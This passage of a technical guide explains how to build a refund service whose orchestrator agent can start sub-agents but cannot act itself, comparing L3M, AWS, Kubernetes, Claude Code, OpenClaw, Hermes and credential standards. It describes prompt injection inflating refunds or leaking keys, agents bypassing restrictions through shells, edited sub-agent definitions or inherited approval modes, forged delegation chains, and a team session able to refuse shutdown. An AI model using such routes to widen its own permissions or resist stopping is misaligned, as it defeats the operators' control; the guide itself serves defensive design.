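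Grida's specification gives the best argument against any such relaxation. If a parent could give a child wider permissions than its own, engineers would have to re-audit the whole tree at every point where one agent can start another. This burden is serious when the parent chooses how much wider to go, but much smaller when the roles are fixed and each agent may start only certain roles. *AGENTCAP* (2026) otherwise follows attenuation, but it requires an explicit rule for every pair of agent types before one may delegate to the other. With rules like these, a reviewer of the refund service can see that the orchestrator may start readers, payers and mailers, that none of them may start other agents, and that the whole system can therefore look up orders, issue refunds and send email. The reviewer has to repeat the review only when the roles or the rules change.

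Role grants lose a safeguard, because a stricter parent no longer limits an over-generous role. When Chen and colleagues audited OpenCode, they found that the main agents had to ask the user before reading .env files, which often contain passwords, but the settings for an exploring sub-agent let it read them without asking. Under strict attenuation, the sub-agent would have had to ask too.

### How L3M issues grants and budgets

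L3M, the harness built at Amazon, shows how attenuation works in practice. Eisenach and colleagues record permissions in a ledger, a list of which agents exist, which agent started each one and what permissions each received. Entries can be added to the ledger but never removed. A new agent gets its permissions in these steps:

1. A human writes a root grant for the first agent, with separate entries for such things as network access, running commands and spawning. No agent can change this grant.
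2. The agent asks the harness to start a child with a particular grant.
3. The harness reads the parent's grant from the ledger, so nothing that the parent's model writes can affect the comparison.
4. If the requested grant lies within the parent's, the harness records it and admits the child. If any part is wider, the harness refuses the request.
5. When the child starts, the harness offers its model only the tools that its grant covers.

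In step 4, L3M refuses an excessive request, whereas Metis's formula trims it to an acceptable one. With trimming, a payer might start without its refund tool and fail halfway through the job. A refusal reveals the problem before work begins. *AGENTCAP* also rejects a request for wider permissions as malformed.

An agent can't avoid these checks by giving itself permissions, because only its parent or a human can write the record that holds its grant, and the harness rejects self-grants. The right to spawn has three levels. At "off", an agent can't start children. At "drive", it can start children, but the harness retires each one as soon as the call that started it returns. At "persist", children can continue after that call. For a refund orchestrator, "drive" would be the natural choice, because a payer isn't needed after it returns its confirmation.

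L3M measures a budget in model calls, and a parent lends part of its own budget to each child. If the refund orchestrator has 100 calls and lends 30 to a reader and 20 to a payer, it has 50 left, and the harness would refuse a loan of 60. When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent. An injected orchestrator therefore cannot get more model calls by starting more agents. However, the budget does not limit how much money is refunded, and one model call is enough to request a 200-dollar refund.

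Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language for writing both software and machine-checked proofs about it. They proved that a child's grant at spawn never exceeds its parent's, that no agent can grant permissions to itself, and that the children's budgets plus what the parent has left never exceed the parent's original limit. The spawning proof covers only a single decision to admit a child, and the budget proof covers only a single batch of loans, not later loans or returns.

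A child may receive access to its parent's own Git branches, which the parent's stored grant does not list, so even a direct child of the root can hold a grant that goes beyond the root's stored grant. For a whole tree of agents, Eisenach and colleagues therefore proved that every agent's grant lies within the root's stored grant combined with each ancestor's own branches and mail permissions.

For these proofs, Eisenach and colleagues also trust Lean's checker and compiler, the Linux kernel, six small files of C code and several other programs, and they assume that no untrusted agent can write to the ledger. An agent with a permission called "wild", which lets it run commands without a sandbox, could change the ledger or its own grant with one command, and only a review step could stop it. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the separate checks together make the whole system safe, but they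 have not proved it.

L3M's rule requires each child's grant at spawn to lie within its parent's, so the parent must hold all the authority that its children divide, apart from small additions such as the branches. For example, Eisenach and colleagues divide research on private code between an agent that can read the code but has no network access and an agent that can search the web but cannot read the code. Neither can leak the code alone. But their diagram shows both agents as children of one parent, so that parent must have access to both the code and the web. The split therefore protects against an attacker who controls one child, but not one who controls the parent.

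L3M allows two ways around this. Grants can change after a child starts, and the harness checks a new grant against its issuer, which may be a grandparent or a human. A human could therefore give a payer the refund permission that its orchestrator lacks, but would have to repeat this for every new payer. Alternatively, a human could set up one permanent payer with its own root grant and let the orchestrator send it messages. The orchestrator would still lack the refund permission, but it would be assigning work to an existing agent instead of spawning one.

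### Granting without using in older systems

Long before AI agents existed, computer systems let people grant permissions they could not use themselves. In the cloud service AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a program can take on. A user with the PassRole permission can attach a role to a service without having the role's permissions. An administrator sets this up with three policies. A policy on the role lists its permissions, a trust policy names the service that may take on the role, and a policy on the user lists the roles the user may pass. The user can then start a virtual machine with one of those roles, and programs on the machine get temporary credentials for that role. In the refund service, the orchestrator would be the user and the payer would be the machine.

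AWS warns about this use in its documentation. In its example, Alice may not perform any actions on S3, AWS's storage service, but if she can pass a role that allows them to another service, that service can perform them on her behalf. AWS therefore tells administrators to make sure that users cannot pass a role with more permissions than the administrators want them to have. On its security blog, AWS gives stricter advice for users without full access, which is that the roles they can pass should not grant more than they already have. An administrator who followed that advice would be back to attenuation, and the refund orchestrator could not start a working payer. The stricter advice makes sense if the user controls what the service does with the role, as Alice seems to.

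AWS warns that a person who can create a role and attach any policy to it can escalate their own permissions, so it generally recommends giving this power only to administrators. An orchestrator should likewise be able to choose the payer role but not edit it. AWS does not log the use of PassRole separately, because PassRole is a permission and not an operation, so an investigator has to look for the role in the record of the machine or function that received it. An issuer for agents could avoid this by logging the role, the parent and the task each time it starts a sub-agent.

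Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, uses attenuation by default but allows explicit exceptions. According to its *Using RBAC Authorization*, a user may normally create or change a role only if the user already has every permission in it. The same condition applies to binding a role, which means giving it to someone. An administrator can grant a user the "escalate" permission to put any permission into a role, or the "bind" permission to give out a role without having its permissions.

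The refund orchestrator needs the equivalent of "bind" for its three roles, and should never have "escalate". The Kubernetes documentation includes a sample rule of this type, which lets a user give out three named roles within one part of the system. If the administrator leaves out the names, the user can give out any role. The sample does not restrict who receives a role, so the user could take the most powerful of the three. L3M's ban on self-grants would prevent this. The documentation recommends regularly reviewing such settings for ways a user could gain more power.

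The working group that designed SPKI, an experimental 1990s standard for digital certificates that carry permissions, considered separating the power to delegate a permission from the power to use it, but decided against it. An SPKI certificate gives a permission to whoever holds a particular cryptographic key, and may also let that person delegate the permission. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) explains that the group saw no benefit in stopping people who can delegate a permission from using it themselves, because they could create a second key, delegate the permission to it and use that key.

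The group also debated how to limit further delegation. Some members wanted no limit, because a person who is barred from delegating can still lend out a key or sign requests for someone else. Others wanted a maximum number of steps. The group chose a yes or no for each certificate, partly because nobody could predict the right number of steps, and partly because a maximum would not control how many people received the permission at each step. The second reason also applies to agents. Grida recommends a maximum depth of five levels, but a refund orchestrator could start a thousand payers at the first level.

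### Does a parent act through its child?

SPKI's argument leads to the strongest objection to separating delegation from execution. If a payer does whatever its task says, the orchestrator that writes the task can issue refunds through the payer, even without refund authority of its own.

The objection is right that delegation gives an agent influence over what its sub-agents do. Eisenach and colleagues cite Miller and Shapiro's distinction between what someone is permitted to do and what they can bring about. Taking away the refund tool changes what the orchestrator is permitted to do, but by itself may not change what it can bring about.

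But SPKI's conclusion depends on the delegator controlling the new key. The refund orchestrator need not hold a payer's credentials, choose the payer's program or change its limits. Without any of these powers, the orchestrator can affect a payer only by starting it and giving it a task. The shop can restrict both in four main ways, which prevent different problems.

Fixed role definitions are the minimum. The engineers write the payer's standing instructions and choose its model, tools and limits, and the orchestrator can only ask for "a payer". Without this restriction, the objection holds completely, because the orchestrator could create a sub-agent with any tools and instructions. Fixed roles limit the kinds of action the orchestrator can bring about, but it can still ask a payer to refund the wrong order.

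*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) argues that fixed roles are not enough when a parent chooses tasks at runtime. It proposes also checking the requested permissions against what the task needs. For example, a payer handling order 4417 does not need permission to refund other orders. The paper assigns this check to the orchestrator and leaves only enforcement to a separate layer. The orchestrator could catch an excessive request from a sub-agent, but if it had already been misled, it would probably approve its own mistake. It is therefore better for an outside issuer to do the check.

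A restricted task form limits what the orchestrator can send the payer. Instead of writing free text, the orchestrator would fill in an order number, an amount and a reason from a fixed list. Instructions planted in a customer's message could then no longer reach the payer's model as prose. L3M applies the same idea in the opposite direction by limiting a sub-agent's reply to one of three words. The orchestrator could still enter a wrong value, such as 200 dollars for the 60-dollar lamp. To prevent this, the engineers could remove the amount from the form and have the payment system look up the price, so that the orchestrator chose only which orders to refund. The shop would then need another procedure for partial refunds, such as 15 dollars for a scratched lamp.

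An issuer that checks each request can catch many wrong values. Before it starts a payer, it could confirm from the shop's records that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in, that the amount is no more than the price, and that nobody has refunded the order. The orchestrator must not be able to change these records. The issuer should also keep running totals, because a limit on each refund does not limit the number of refunds. An orchestrator that started 50 payers, each with a limit of $200, could pay out $10,000.

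*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes totals of this kind. Software outside the agents sets six ceilings at the start of a session, including how many irreversible effects the agents may cause and how much computing they may use, and tracks them along the whole chain. The ceilings can only go down from one agent to the next. *Bounded Agents* also limits each agent's permissions to the overlap between its parent's permissions and its role's. That rule would leave a spawn-only orchestrator's sub-agents unable to execute anything, so the orchestrator would have to adopt the ceilings without it. An issuer with good records and totals still can't check facts that the records leave out, such as whether the lamp arrived broken.

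Outside approval can cover such cases, because a person who looks at a photograph of the lamp may notice something that no rule could check. The approver should see the order and the photograph, since the orchestrator's summary could repeat the customer's false story. Approval also becomes less useful if people have to give it too often. Eisenach and colleagues cite a finding that users approve about 93% of the permission requests in Claude Code, and conclude that asking about every action is not real oversight. The shop might therefore ask a person to approve only refunds above 100 dollars, or a customer's third refund in a month. With all four restrictions in place, a customer who lies about the 60-dollar lamp can still get 60 dollars, but a message that misleads the orchestrator can no longer raise the refund to 200 dollars or cause a refund for someone else's order.

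## Setting up an orchestrator that can start sub-agents but not act

To set up a spawn-only orchestrator, the engineers work through six steps:

1. List every tool the orchestrator has.
2. Remove the tools that act.
3. Restrict which kinds of sub-agent it may start.
4. Put the definitions of those sub-agents where no agent can edit them.
5. Limit how deeply sub-agents can nest, how many can run and for how long.
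6. Decide who may stop a sub-agent.

Claude Code and OpenClaw support most of these steps. Hermes has good limits but gives sub-agents only the tools their parent has, and Infobip's orchestrators have no tools to remove. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* covers Claude Code up to version 2.1.314, and the OpenClaw, Hermes and Infobip manuals are undated. Because these products change quickly, engineers should check each setting against the version they run.

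### Listing the tools and removing those that act

The list of tools should come from the running agent, because a configuration file may not show which tools the agent actually has. In Claude Code, an agent whose definition has no tool list gets every available tool, and turning on memory for a sub-agent also gives it tools to read, write and edit files. OpenClaw works out an agent's tools from several layers of rules, including a general profile, global settings and restrictions that depend on who sent the message.

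A tool acts if it changes something outside the agent or sends information out. Refund tools, email tools and file editors act, and so does a general shell, which runs any command the model writes. A tool that fetches web pages also acts, because the address it requests can carry private data to an outside server. The refund orchestrator receives each customer's message as input, so it needs none of these tools.

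Listing the tools an orchestrator may use is safer than listing those it may not, because a list of forbidden tools allows any tool added later. In Claude Code, an engineer can write a definition for the orchestrator and start the session with the `--agent` option, which gives the main agent that definition's tool list. If the list contains only `Agent`, the orchestrator can start sub-agents and do nothing else.

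The payer then needs a refund tool that its parent lacks. In Claude Code, the engineers can supply one through an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, by listing the server in the payer's own definition instead of the session's settings. Claude Code connects the server when the payer starts and disconnects it when the payer finishes, and the main agent never receives its tools. Anthropic says sub-agents inherit the built-in tools "available in the main conversation" but does not explain whether restricting the main agent's built-in tools also restricts theirs.

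A session-wide ban is the wrong way to keep the orchestrator from acting. When an engineer forbids a shell command in Claude Code's settings, the rule applies to both the main agent and its sub-agents. A similar ban on the refund tool would also stop the payer sub-agent from issuing refunds.

OpenClaw's `delegateToolsTo` setting is designed for this split. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool policy* gives the example of an "intake" agent that cannot run commands or edit files but can hand work to a "coder" agent that can. Normally, OpenClaw would apply the intake agent's restrictions to the coder too. The setting exempts only the agents that the operator names, and only from the intake agent's own list of forbidden tools. A model cannot request the exemption when it spawns a sub-agent, and the coder cannot pass it to a third agent.

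The exception does not lift restrictions set by a list of permitted tools, so the operator has to list the tools the intake agent is forbidden to use. The intake agent can use any new tool until somebody adds it to the forbidden list. The example forbids only five tools, so an operator who copies it may leave the intake agent able to send messages or browse the web.

Hermes makes this step difficult. According to Nous Research's *Subagent Delegation*, each sub-agent inherits its parent's toolsets, and the parent's model cannot specify others. Removing the refund tool from the parent therefore also removes it from every sub-agent that pays refunds. Nous Research recommends giving the parent whatever tools the delegated work will need.

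Hermes also uses the word "orchestrator" differently, to mean a sub-agent that can start others. It calls sub-agents that cannot do so leaves. Orchestrators still have tools that act, and both kinds keep `execute_code`, which lets a model call tools from a program it writes. An optional plugin can run each sub-agent under a separate profile with its own credentials, skills and rules for using the terminal. That comes closer to a role grant, but Nous Research does not list tools among what a profile supplies.

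Infobip does this step automatically once engineers configure an agent as an orchestrator. But its sample prompt has the orchestrator retry or reassign a task when a sub-agent fails. This is risky for refunds, because a payer may fail after sending the money and a retry could then send it again, so the payment system's check for earlier refunds matters here too.

### Restricting which sub-agents it may start

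A spawn-only orchestrator can still bring about whatever its most powerful sub-agent can do. In Claude Code, engineers can limit which kinds of sub-agent it starts by writing `Agent(reader, payer, mailer)` in its tool list. The orchestrator's model then sees only those three kinds, and a request for any other fails. The limit works only for a main agent started with `--agent`, so the orchestrator should be the main agent. Claude Code ignores the names in parentheses in a sub-agent's definition, so a sub-agent that may spawn others can start any kind the settings don't forbid.

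The names matter because Claude Code includes two sub-agents, `general-purpose` and `claude`, that have every tool available to sub-agents. If the model starts a sub-agent without naming a kind, Claude Code uses `general-purpose`. The model can also start a fork, a sub-agent that copies the current conversation and its tools. The engineers can forbid all three in the settings as a backup to the list of names. For sessions that run without a person, another setting removes every built-in kind of sub-agent.

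OpenClaw's equivalent is `allowAgents`, which lists the agents that another agent may start. It is separate from `delegateToolsTo`, so the operator has to list the coder in both. In Hermes, the profile plugin lets the model choose from names the operator has configured, and Hermes rejects a task that uses any other name.

### Keeping the definitions out of reach

Claude Code reads sub-agent definitions from five places, in descending order of priority: the organisation's managed settings, the command that starts the session, the project folder, the user's home folder and installed plugins. If two definitions have the same name, it uses the one with the higher priority. Administrators control the managed settings, so the definitions of the refund orchestrator and its three sub-agents belong there. If an agent then creates another `payer` file in the project folder, Claude Code ignores it.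 If the agent uses a new name instead, that name is not on the orchestrator's list.

A small company without managed settings can pass the definitions on the command line. They last for one session, and Claude Code never saves them to disk. The script that contains the command still needs protection from the agents.

OpenClaw keeps its delegation settings in the operator's configuration and records a policy for each sub-agent when that sub-agent starts. If the operator adds a `delegateToolsTo` permission, existing sub-agents do not gain it. If the operator removes one, OpenClaw blocks later actions that depended on it, even by sub-agents that are already running. It does not reverse actions that have begun.

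### Limiting depth, number and running time

The table shows the default limits in the three products that document them.

| | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of sub-agents below the main agent | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Sub-agents at once | 20 per session | 5 per parent | 10 |
| Limit on each sub-agent's run | None unless the definition sets `maxTurns` | Timeout in seconds, where 0 means none | 250 turns |

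The refund service needs only one level of sub-agents, since its readers, payers and mailers have no reason to start their own. OpenClaw's defaults are much looser. Its *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists a limit of five active children per agent, down to the fifth level, so one main agent could have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 active sub-agents beneath it. The caps apply to each parent separately, and OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* confirms that none of them limits the whole installation. When Cai and colleagues tested OpenClaw, its sub-agents could not start others by default, so an operator who relied on that behaviour now has to set the depth to 1 to keep it.

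Hermes has a safer default depth, but an operator can raise it without limit. Nous Research warns that three levels with three sub-agents each can produce 27 leaf agents running at once. Setting `orchestrator_enabled: false` turns every sub-agent into a leaf, whatever role its parent requested.

Claude Code lets at most 20 sub-agents run at once, but it doesn't cap the total for a session, so a misled orchestrator could start payers one after another all day. The outside issuer's running total of refunds protects better against this. The limit of 20 also doesn't apply to sessions in the high-effort "ultracode" mode, and a sub-agent that resumes after finishing takes a place without being checked against the limit.

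A time limit is harder to set well. Hermes used to stop a sub-agent after 300 seconds, and later after 600, but these limits kept ending jobs that were still making progress. It now has no overall time limit by default. It interrupts a sub-agent that shows no progress for 450 seconds, or for 1,200 seconds while a tool is running.

For the payer, a turn limit works better than a time limit, which could cut off a refund halfway. Claude Code's `maxTurns` is only a soft limit, because the main agent can use the `SendMessage` tool to resume a sub-agent that has reached it. An orchestrator without that tool cannot resume the payer, so the limit is firm.

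### Deciding who may stop a sub-agent

The shop's staff should be able to stop any agent, the orchestrator at most the sub-agents it started, and the payer none.

Hermes comes closest to this arrangement. A parent's model uses one tool, `delegate_task`, to start, redirect and stop sub-agents, and it can control only those in its own tree. A leaf agent does not have the tool, so it cannot stop other agents. When a user issues the stop command, Hermes ends the session's background sub-agents and the agents beneath them.

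If a person explicitly stops a parent's run in OpenClaw, OpenClaw cancels that run's sub-agents and their descendants, and reports an error if any cancellation is incomplete. If the parent finishes normally or reaches its time limit, its sub-agents keep running, so a refund orchestrator that times out can leave a payer sub-agent running. One kind of abort request also leaves sub-agents running unless it names a particular run.

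If the main agent stops a sub-agent in Claude Code, a later message can start it again. But if a person stops the sub-agent, or the shop's own software does so through Anthropic's development kit, Claude Code refuses further messages to it from the main agent. Background sub-agents without their own tool list can also keep `SendMessage` and `TaskStop`, the tool for stopping tasks, although a payer needs neither.

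Claude Code's agent teams, in which separate sessions work under a lead, give the lead less control. The lead can ask a session to shut down, but the session can refuse with an explanation. A person can stop the session directly.

A stopped agent may already have acted. If Hermes restarts while a sub-agent is running, it records the outcome as "unknown" because it cannot prove which outside effects took place. The refund service should likewise treat a stopped payer's outcome as unknown and check the payment system before starting another payer.

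### Claude Code's delegate mode

Claude Code once had a mode that applied part of this procedure automatically. Osmani (2026) reported in *Claude Code Swarms* that agent teams arrived in February 2026. claudefa.st's *Agent Teams Controls* describes a "delegate mode" for the lead, which a user switched on by pressing Shift+Tab after starting a team. The lead could then only start, message and shut down other sessions and manage the task list. The mode was meant to keep the lead from doing the work itself, and the guide does not present it as a security measure.

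*Orchestrator-Only*, a guide to the same arrangement, lists its drawbacks. The lead could not make even a quick fix, the workers needed fuller instructions because the lead could not work alongside them, and the running cost was the highest of any team design in the guide. The guide also suggests a variation in which workers temporarily become coordinators, which would again give one agent the power both to delegate and to act.

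The mode appears to be gone, since neither Anthropic's list of permission modes for sub-agents nor its guide to teams includes it. Anthropic acknowledges that a lead sometimes starts on the tasks itself, but it only suggests telling the lead to wait.

Delegate mode also had a reported fault in which sessions that the lead started afterwards lost their tools too. Without a first-hand bug report or a statement from Anthropic, this remains unconfirmed. It would fit the rule that new team members start in the lead's permission mode, which is another way a worker can inherit restrictions that leave it without the tools it needs.

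Teams are a poor choice for the refund service in any case. By default, members run inside the lead's terminal, where they ignore the MCP servers in their own definitions and load those in the project and user settings, so the engineers would have to put the refund server in those shared settings. Claude Code also approves a team member's plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so plan approval is not a second check on a refund. Teams are off by default, and the shop should leave them off.

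### Common leaks

A general shell is the most serious gap in the tool restrictions, because it can replace almost any tool the engineers removed. Anthropic gives the example of a research sub-agent with three reading tools and a shell, and describes it as unable to edit or write files. The sub-agent lacks dedicated editing tools, but it can still write a file with a shell command if the session's approval rules allow it.

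Engineers can restrict a shell with a hook, a script that checks each tool call before it runs. Anthropic's sample hook is meant to allow only database queries that read data, and it blocks commands containing words such as DELETE. A command that deletes an ordinary file contains none of the blocked words, so it passes. The shorter of Anthropic's two versions of the script also allows REPLACE and MERGE, which can change data. On macOS and Linux, the hook fails and blocks nothing unless the script is executable. If the orchestrator acts through the shell, its transcript will contain shell commands, when it should contain only requests to start sub-agents.

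Write access to the sub-agent definitions is easier to overlook. Claude Code watches the project and home folders for changes to these files, detects an edit within a few seconds, and applies it the next time it starts that sub-agent. An agent that can edit the files could therefore add a shell to the payer's tool list without anyone restarting the program. If a sub-agent uses a tool that isn't in the definition the engineers reviewed, that is a sign of such an edit, and comparing the current file with the reviewed copy shows what changed.

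Shared configuration can give an agent tools, logins, instructions or approvals it shouldn't have. If the refund server is in the session's settings, the refund tool appears in the orchestrator's tool list unless a narrower list excludes it. In OpenClaw, every agent can fall back on shared login profiles, and no setting prevents this, so the payer's login belongs in the payer's own folder. Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes can all load a project's instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, into new sub-agents. If several unrelated sub-agents suddenly follow the same strange instruction, this file is the first place to look.

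Approval rules spread between agents in a similar way. If the main session in Claude Code runs in a mode that skips permission prompts, its sub-agents do too, even if their definitions specify a stricter mode. If a person approves a background sub-agent's request for the rest of the session, the approval also covers the main agent. Sub-agents in Docker's agent software also inherit the session's safety mode. Engineers can notice the problem when an action goes ahead without the prompt they expected.

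Documentation is not enough to confirm which permissions sub-agents run with. In *Claude Dynamic Workflows Use Incorrect Permissions*, the security company PromptArmor reports that Anthropic promised sub-agents in Claude Code's workflow feature would always run in a restricted mode. PromptArmor found that they instead inherited the session's mode, even when that mode skipped approval.

Engineers can easily spot an extra general-purpose sub-agent in Claude Code's transcript, which shows each delegation as the sub-agent's name followed by a short description. If a line begins with `general-purpose` where they expected `payer`, the orchestrator has bypassed the roles.

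Some smaller mistakes also remove a restriction without an obvious error:

- Claude Code ignores a misspelled field. If an engineer writes `tool` instead of `tools`, the sub-agent has no tool list and inherits everything available. The debug log names the unrecognized field.
- If someone deletes the orchestrator's definition and then resumes an old session, Claude Code shows a warning and continues with the default tools.
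- Claude Code skips the hooks in a project's sub-agent file until a person has marked that folder as trusted, but it still runs the sub-agent. An unattended session does not count as trusted.
- OpenClaw can start a sub-agent as a visible session that a person can type into. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* exempts these sessions from the built-in tool bans, whereas *Sub-agent tool policy* keeps most of the bans in place. An operator who depends on a ban should add it to the configuration, which applies in both accounts.

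### A configuration for the refund service

The following Claude Code configuration uses managed settings, so that no file in the project or home folder can override it. The orchestrator's definition has three lines, followed by its written instructions:

```yaml
name: refund-orchestrator
description: Decides what each customer message requires
tools: Agent(reader, payer, mailer)
```

The payer's definition includes its own MCP server, which offers a single tool for issuing refunds:

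```yaml
name: payer
description: Issues one refund on one order
tools: mcp__refunds__*
mcpServers:
  - refunds:
      type: stdio
      command: refund-server
maxTurns: 5
omitClaudeMd: true
```

The reader and the mailer have similar files, with servers called `orders` and `email`. These settings apply to the whole session:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["mcp__orders__*", "mcp__refunds__*", "mcp__email__*"],
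    "deny": ["Agent(general-purpose)", "Agent(claude)", "Agent(fork)"]
  },
  "env": {
    "CLAUDE_AGENT_SDK_DISABLE_BUILTIN_AGENTS": "1",
    "CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_SUBAGENT_SPAWN_DEPTH": "1",
    "CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS": "3"
  }
}
```

The shop's software starts a new unattended session for each customer message, with `--agent refund-orchestrator` and the `dontAsk` permission mode, which refuses any action that would otherwise need a person's approval. Starting a new session each time avoids resuming an old one whose agent definition has disappeared.

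| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Claude Code requires both. The orchestrator's model uses the descriptions to choose a sub-agent. |
| `tools: Agent(...)` | The orchestrator can start three kinds of sub-agent. It has no shell, no file editor, and no tool for resuming or stopping a payer. |
| `tools: mcp__refunds__*` | The payer gets only the refund server's tool. |
| `mcpServers` and the lines below it | The server connects only while a payer is running, and the orchestrator does not receive its tool. |
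| `maxTurns: 5` | A payer needs only a few turns. The orchestrator cannot extend the limit. |
| `omitClaudeMd: true` | Instructions planted in a shared project file do not reach the payer at startup. |
| `allow` | The sub-agents can use their tools without a prompt. The rule does not give those tools to the orchestrator. |
| `deny` | This blocks the catch-all sub-agents and forks if someone later loosens the orchestrator's list. |
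| `..._DISABLE_BUILTIN_AGENTS` | An unattended session has no built-in sub-agents to fall back on. |
| `..._SPAWN_DEPTH` | Readers, payers and mailers cannot start other agents. |
| `..._CONCURRENT_SUBAGENTS` | A misled orchestrator can run at most three sub-agents at once. |

Before using the configuration, the engineers should start a payer and confirm that it has exactly one tool. If the tool list matches no tools, Claude Code usually reports the faulty entry instead of starting the sub-agent. These files don't limit refund amounts, so the refund server still needs its own checks on the amount.

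## Issuing credentials that only the sub-agent can use

In the configuration above, the orchestrator has no refund tool, but anyone who holds the payment system's credential can issue refunds without one. A credential is data that proves a sender may use a service. Many services accept an API key, a long secret string that works for whoever sends it. Suppose the engineers put the payer's key in the orchestrator's instructions so that the orchestrator can include it in each payer's task. A planted message could then lead the orchestrator's model to copy the key into a task for the mailer, and the mailer would email it to the attacker. The attacker could then issue refunds from any computer, where the tool lists don't apply.

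*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards, bars language models from accessing an agent's credentials or those of its tools. It also advises against fixed API keys for agents, which do not identify the sender, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. Bu (2026), commenting on the draft on a working group's mailing list, favours separating the planning model from the component that uses credentials, so that if an injection misleads the planner, the other component can still enforce its own narrower policy.

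An agent with a shell can read a key from a file even if the key was never shown to its model. The payer's credential should therefore work only for the payer, and only for the current refund.

### An 80-dollar refund from request to log

A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The reader finds order 5120, with a price of 80 dollars, and the orchestrator decides on a full refund. With an issuer outside the agents, the refund could proceed like this:

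1. The orchestrator asks the issuer for a payer and gives the order number, the amount and a reason from a fixed list.
2. The issuer confirms that this orchestrator may start payers, and compares the request with the shop's records.
3. The payer starts. Its refund server creates a new pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and sends the public key to the issuer.
4. The issuer sends the credential straight to the refund server. The orchestrator learns only the payer's name.
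5. The payer's model requests the refund, and the refund server attaches the credential and a fresh signature.
6. The payment service checks both, refunds 80 dollars and marks the credential as used.
7. The issuer and the payment service log what they did under the same credential number.

The orchestrator's software has a credential of its own for step 1, which the payment service does not accept.

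In step 3, the issuer has to verify that the key comes from a real payer. SPIFFE, a widely used system for giving identities to programs, checks facts about a running program and its environment before issuing it a short-lived certificate. Two agents inside one program would share an identity, so a separate program has to hold the payer's key. In the Claude Code configuration, this can be the refund server, which starts when the payer does.

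The signature in step 5 follows RFC 9449, a 2023 standard known as DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"). An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. A DPoP token contains a fingerprint of the holder's public key. For each request, the holder signs a short message that contains the request's method and address, the time, and a unique number. The payment service verifies the signature and checks that the key matches the fingerprint. An orchestrator that finds the token in a log cannot use it without the private key. The signed message does not cover the request body, which contains the amount, so the credential itself has to include the amount.

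The payer's credential might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "refund-issuer",
  "sub": "shop-refunds",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payer-731",
    "act": {"sub": "refund-orchestrator"}
  },
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "refund",
    "order": "5120",
    "amount": "80.00 USD",
    "reason": "arrived-broken"
  }],
  "cnf": {"jkt": "FINGERPRINT-OF-PUBLIC-KEY"},
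  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796472120,
  "jti": "c-90417"
}
```

Most of these fields also appear in the delegation token that Sweeney (2026) proposes in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, another draft submitted to the IETF. The payment service uses them for six checks.

| Check | Field | What the check stops |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | `cnf` | Use by anyone who has only copied the credential |
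| Amount | `amount` | A refund of 200 dollars |
| Purpose | `type`, `order`, `reason` | A refund on another order, or a change of payout account |
| Service | `aud` | Use at the email service |
| Expiry | `exp` | Use more than two minutes after issue |
| Single use | `jti` | A second refund with the same credential |

Many outside payment companies accept only their own API keys and would ignore these fields. Sweeney's draft covers this case with a delegation server, which keeps the real key in a vault. The agent presents its own limited token, and the server checks it, calls the payment company and returns only the response. An attacker who controls the agent's computer can still use its token and private key until the token expires, so Sweeney overstates the protection in arguing that a compromised agent has no credential to steal. The vault also holds every valuable key, so the shop has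 to run it where no agent can read its files.

### Recording who acts for whom

The `act` field comes from RFC 8693, a 2020 standard for token exchange. A program sends the issuer a subject token, which identifies the party it is acting for, and can include an actor token, which identifies the program itself. The issuer returns a new token that names the current actor in `act` and can nest earlier actors inside it. In the refund credential, payer-731 is the current actor and the orchestrator is an earlier one. An optional `may_act` field restricts who may act for the subject.

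This field records a delegation chain but does not limit it. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the field names each actor but not the limits that applied at each step, and that the issuer writes it without signed confirmation from the delegating agent. Their draft would add both the limits and the confirmation.

Ordinary token exchange also relies on attenuation, in which a parent swaps its own token for a narrower one. Sweeney's server accepts only requests strictly narrower than the parent's token. The issuer in the refund service therefore has to create the payer's credential from the shop's policy and use the orchestrator's token only to establish who made the request.

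An attacker can also make the record false without forging anything. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* describes how someone with two genuine tokens could combine parts of their histories. Suppose a compromised program holds one token from a refund that a manager approved and another that identifies a payer working on a different order. It submits both in a single exchange. The standard does not require the issuer to check that the tokens belong together, so the issuer finds each one valid and signs a chain that falsely shows the manager approving the second refund. Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for every handoff, naming both agents, both tokens and the permissions passed on. In the refund service, the issuer already has the spawn request from step 1, so it can write the chain from that record instead of from tokens that agents supply.

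The log needs similar protection. In *Bounded Agents*, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing or removing an entry in the middle leaves a hash that doesn't match. This check misses deletion of the newest entries, so the operator should regularly publish the latest hash somewhere else. The system also blocks all actions while the log is unreachable. This delay is acceptable for refunds, since a customer can wait an hour for an 80-dollar refund.

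### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

Some tokens let their holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The best known is the macaroon, which Google researchers and others introduced in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. With a secret key K, the issuer and then a holder compute

s₀ = HMAC(K, token number)

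s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "refunds of at most 200 dollars")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "order 5120, at most 80 dollars")

The finished token contains its number, the two conditions and s₂. The payment service has K, so it repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches s₂. Anyone with the token can add a third condition by using s₂ as the next key, but they can't remove the second condition, because that would require s₁, which cannot be worked out from s₂.

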